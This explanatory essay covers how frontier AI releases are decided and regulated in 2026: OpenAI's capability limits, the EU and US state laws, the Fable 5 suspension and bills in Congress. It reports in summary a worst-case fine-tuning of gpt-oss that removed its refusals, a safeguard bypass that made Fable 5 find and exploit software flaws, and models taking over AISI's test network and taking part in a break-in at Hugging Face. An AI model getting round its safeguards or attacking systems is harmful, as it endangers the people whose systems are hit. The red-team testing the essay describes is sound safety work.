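On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Before its models passed each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

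This resembles the if-then commitments of 2023, except that all the leading companies would have to follow it and the limits would apply to general ability instead of a particular skill such as hacking. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity and thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a good test, given how much harder Astra was to monitor than its predecessor.

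Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until someone answers those questions, their proposal would not stop any particular training run.

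Their argument for shared rules is stronger. Without them, a careful company falls behind, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But even with an agreed enforcer, people would argue about whether a company's safeguards were good enough for it to pass a limit. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and thinks risk assessment is still too immature to avoid contested judgements.

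### Open weights and the gpt-oss tests

Release is the last decision a developer gets to make about an open-weight model, whereas it is one of several for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Once anyone can download the weights, theft no longer matters, but later training and better tools matter much more.

OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers took the role of a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

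The team first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, it then used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, while letting the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, letting it write and run code. The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed models and other companies' open-weight models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

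This was a much better test for an open-weight release than checking whether the ordinary version refused harmful requests, because it measured how dangerous someone could make the model. OpenAI probably had better training methods and more computing power than most people who might try, so if its experts could not make the model very dangerous, a small criminal group was unlikely to do so soon.

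The comparison with o3 is less convincing, because critics had already questioned whether o3 belonged below High. If OpenAI had underrated o3 in biology, gpt-oss could be weaker than o3 and still be unsafe. The comparison with other open-weight models does not depend on o3's rating, but it addresses only marginal risk, which could be low even if the existing models were dangerous.

The tests also used 2025 methods, and anyone with the weights can now use newer ones. If a developer repeated the worst-case test every few months and learned that its original decision had been wrong, it could only warn people. An open-weight release therefore needs a larger margin of safety than a closed one, though nobody knows how large it should be.

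### The costs of holding models back

Delays and restrictions also have downsides. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does bring cures forward, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. A delay of a few weeks would lead to far fewer, and might be worthwhile if it prevented a single serious accident. A company can also share some of a model's benefits without releasing it. For example, mathematicians could check and use the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though the version of Claude that found it was unreleased.

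Restricting a model also hurts defenders of computer systems, and the harm grows over time. A restriction can give a few trusted partners time to fix flaws before rivals catch up, as with Mythos Preview. After that, attackers may have similar abilities while most defenders are still waiting for access.

Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies permanently would be a much bigger step. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Some people thought the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

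The sources were anonymous, and neither company has announced such a policy. Their public statements suggest the opposite. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future with widely distributed power is safer. In August, Altman warned about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026). OpenAI makes money by selling access, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the concern is reasonable. A company that kept its best model to itself could use it to pull further ahead of everyone else, and the public would know little about what the model could do.

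An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use prevents strangers from misusing the model, which helps guard against hacking and biological weapons. But the dangers METR described in 2025 would remain, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice when something went wrong.

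## Who should decide, and do the laws look at existing or future models?

Most AI companies set their own capability thresholds, run the tests and judge the results, and they will also earn money from the release. This can bias the decision even if nobody lies, because test results are often ambiguous and a company with a launch date has a reason to read them favourably. It can also test briefly, set a high threshold or leave out an awkward subject. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that people who care about safety feel it too.

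Developers can reply that they know their models best and can test them more thoroughly than outsiders, who often get only a few days and limited access. This is a good reason to involve developers in the testing, but not to let them make the final decision. They also don't have all the expertise, since AISI, which sells no models, built the hardened network that OpenAI's two latest models took over.

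By September 2026, many campaigners wanted the decision to release a model taken out of companies' hands. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally (ARI, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had already made the mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves.

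### What Europe and three American states require

Lawmakers who write rules for future models face much the same problem as evaluators who design tests for them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected models to become dangerous but did not know exactly how, or how best to test for the dangers. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that require companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that lawmakers could write better rules once the dangers were clearer. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws.

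The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which puts binding duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A company can show that it complies by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

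Under the code, a company must assess a model before placing it on the market and send a report to the EU's AI Office. The assessment covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company also runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead.

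The code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached, and to explain its assumptions. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Such forecasts will often be wrong, as OpenAI's was about the Critical threshold, but a written estimate lets the AI Office see how far off it was and ask what the company has prepared.

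Companies do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall it. From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules are less clear about a model that a company uses only internally, because the Act mainly regulates products on the market.

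California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risks of using frontier models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. These developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

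SB 53 does not specify which tests a company must run or what result is too dangerous, and it doesn't require forecasts of later models. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation but cannot block a release. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, which is useful, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is now close to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

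Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could reveal that a company has been cutting corners, but a company may release several models between audits. Like the other two laws, SB 315 does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model.

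### Thirty days' early access

The US had no general federal law on frontier models in 2026, but in May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, after rejecting an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) wrote that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

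The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence.

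The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thought the order had "mandatory implications". Within a month, the government showed how much pressure it could apply without a licensing law.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The government used its export-control powers, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, rather than an AI safety law.

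The order seems to have resulted from a report by researchers at Amazon, not from the technique someone posted on X two days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. Many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic was defending its own product, but comparing a model with others is the right way to estimate marginal risk.

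Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, also objected to how the government had acted. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said it knew of no way to make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

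Fable had been public for three days, and officials could not rule out that a small bypass was the first sign of a larger one. Suspending a model for a few days while experts check is a reasonable response to weak evidence of a serious danger. But the suspension lasted almost three weeks and affected a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that the bypass amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and that Anthropic could not stop this without removing much of the model's ability to program. Anthropic proved him partly wrong by training a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. As he expected, though, the fix made Fable less useful for programming, because the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models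 that could find the same flaws, so the fix probably did little to protect anyone's software.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

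Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. US interests could include much more than computer security, so his remark did little to clarify what a company must do to keep its model on sale.

### Limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

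The evidence behind this request is harder to trace. Fortune (2026) linked the request to worry in Washington about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model, so officials may have been judging GPT-5.6 partly by other models. TechSpot (2026) reported that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got access.

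OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. It sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but its executives said they could not share details of how the White House chose, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. In its announcement, OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

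The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, then ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions and released the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source as saying the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

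This was formally correct, but OpenAI had just watched the same government force a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have been risky. The review seems to have affected the product somewhat. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the changes made the model safer without knowing what they were.

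The review did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from taking part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the limits on who could buy the model did not apply to OpenAI's own tests.

In early August, the White House met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to go over the finished voluntary testing scheme, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The scheme kept the 30-day window and the classified threshold.

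### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work on preventing their models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

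Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does add outside auditors, which is better than a company checking itself. But even if an auditor finds that a model works as intended, it may not be safe to release, because it can still help a criminal.

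The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

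Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively write the Trump administration's existing approach into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The bill would have required testing a model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI's staff used it, but it would cover that attack only if a hacking test counted as internal use.

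It is also the only one of the three bills that directly limits models nobody has trained yet. CAISI could limit how fast the abilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on growth in ability needs an agreed measure of ability, and researchers are far from having one, as the dispute over perplexity shows. Limits on computing power are easier to check but don't cover improvements in methods. In the earlier example of a ninefold yearly gain, a law that froze computing power would still allow a threefold gain from better methods, and more if AI helped companies find them.

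The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, from a week of a person's work to more than seven months. Legislators therefore have to write rules for models much stronger than any they can test.

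### Certifying models like aircraft

Amodei thinks laws based only on disclosure are no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before they can carry passengers. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have to undergo tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations could do so under government inspection. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block the release or reverse it.

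In his November essay, Amodei also proposed evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These additions bring his position closer to the SAFE AI Act. They matter because a certificate needed only for release would not cover companies' internal use of their models.

An official certificate does not guarantee an independent judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on companies' staff in the same way would bring back the conflict of interest it was meant to remove.

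The table compares these proposals with the rules already in place.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Models it reaches | Who outside the company can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary | Models on the EU market, with tests during development and forecasts of later ones | The Commission can demand withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Released models and internal use | Nobody |
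| June executive order | Voluntary | Models with strong hacking ability, from development onwards | Nobody, on paper |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Frontier models of the six signatories | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Advanced models | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Models awaiting release | The regulator, which must approve each one |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models awaiting internal use or release, and the growth of later ones | The Commerce Secretary |
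| Amodei's certification plan | Proposal | Models above a computation threshold | The government, for four kinds of risk |

### The case against licensing

Regulators will make mistakes, and a licensing system makes their mistaken decisions binding. In the invented example described earlier, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test misses 40 of these and flags the other 160, along with 40 harmless models. A regulator who blocked every flagged model would therefore be wrong in one case out of five. Customers might also trust the 40 missed models more because the government had approved them.

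Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, as Amodei acknowledges. A threshold based on training computation could also miss smaller models that become dangerous through better methods or software. Many of the criminals who used AI to break into networks in autumn 2026 relied on older, cheaper models.

Licensing also takes time. The first version of the June order gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the White House cut this to 30 after concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A short review may not find much. Under the EU's code, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. That is four weeks, so a 30-day window leaves almost no time to fix a problem and test again. A longer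 review would keep better tools from defenders for months while foreign competitors caught up.

Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones. If certification costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $200 million spends 5%. OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington while officials tested GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised the government dedicated staff and computing power, but a start-up could do neither. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from some rules, as California does with its strictest duties. Anyone training a frontier model also already spends far more than $10 million on computing. The objection about cost is weaker for a licence that covers only the largest training runs, but it would become serious if the size threshold stayed fixed while computing got cheaper.

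A government also has its own interests. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation affected any decision about a model. But when officials can shut down a product without giving detailed reasons, every company has a motive to stay on good terms with them. For this reason, Amodei's plan would limit the government to four named risks and include protections against political favouritism.

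The events of June are better evidence against unwritten powers than against licensing. A good law could require officials to publish their criteria, explain refusals and decide by a deadline, and could let companies appeal. Under such a law, Anthropic would probably have got Fable back sooner, and OpenAI would have known how to get its customers approved. But no American licence would bind a foreign developer that publishes its weights. The government could keep such a model off American cloud services, but it couldn't stop criminals from running it on their own computers.
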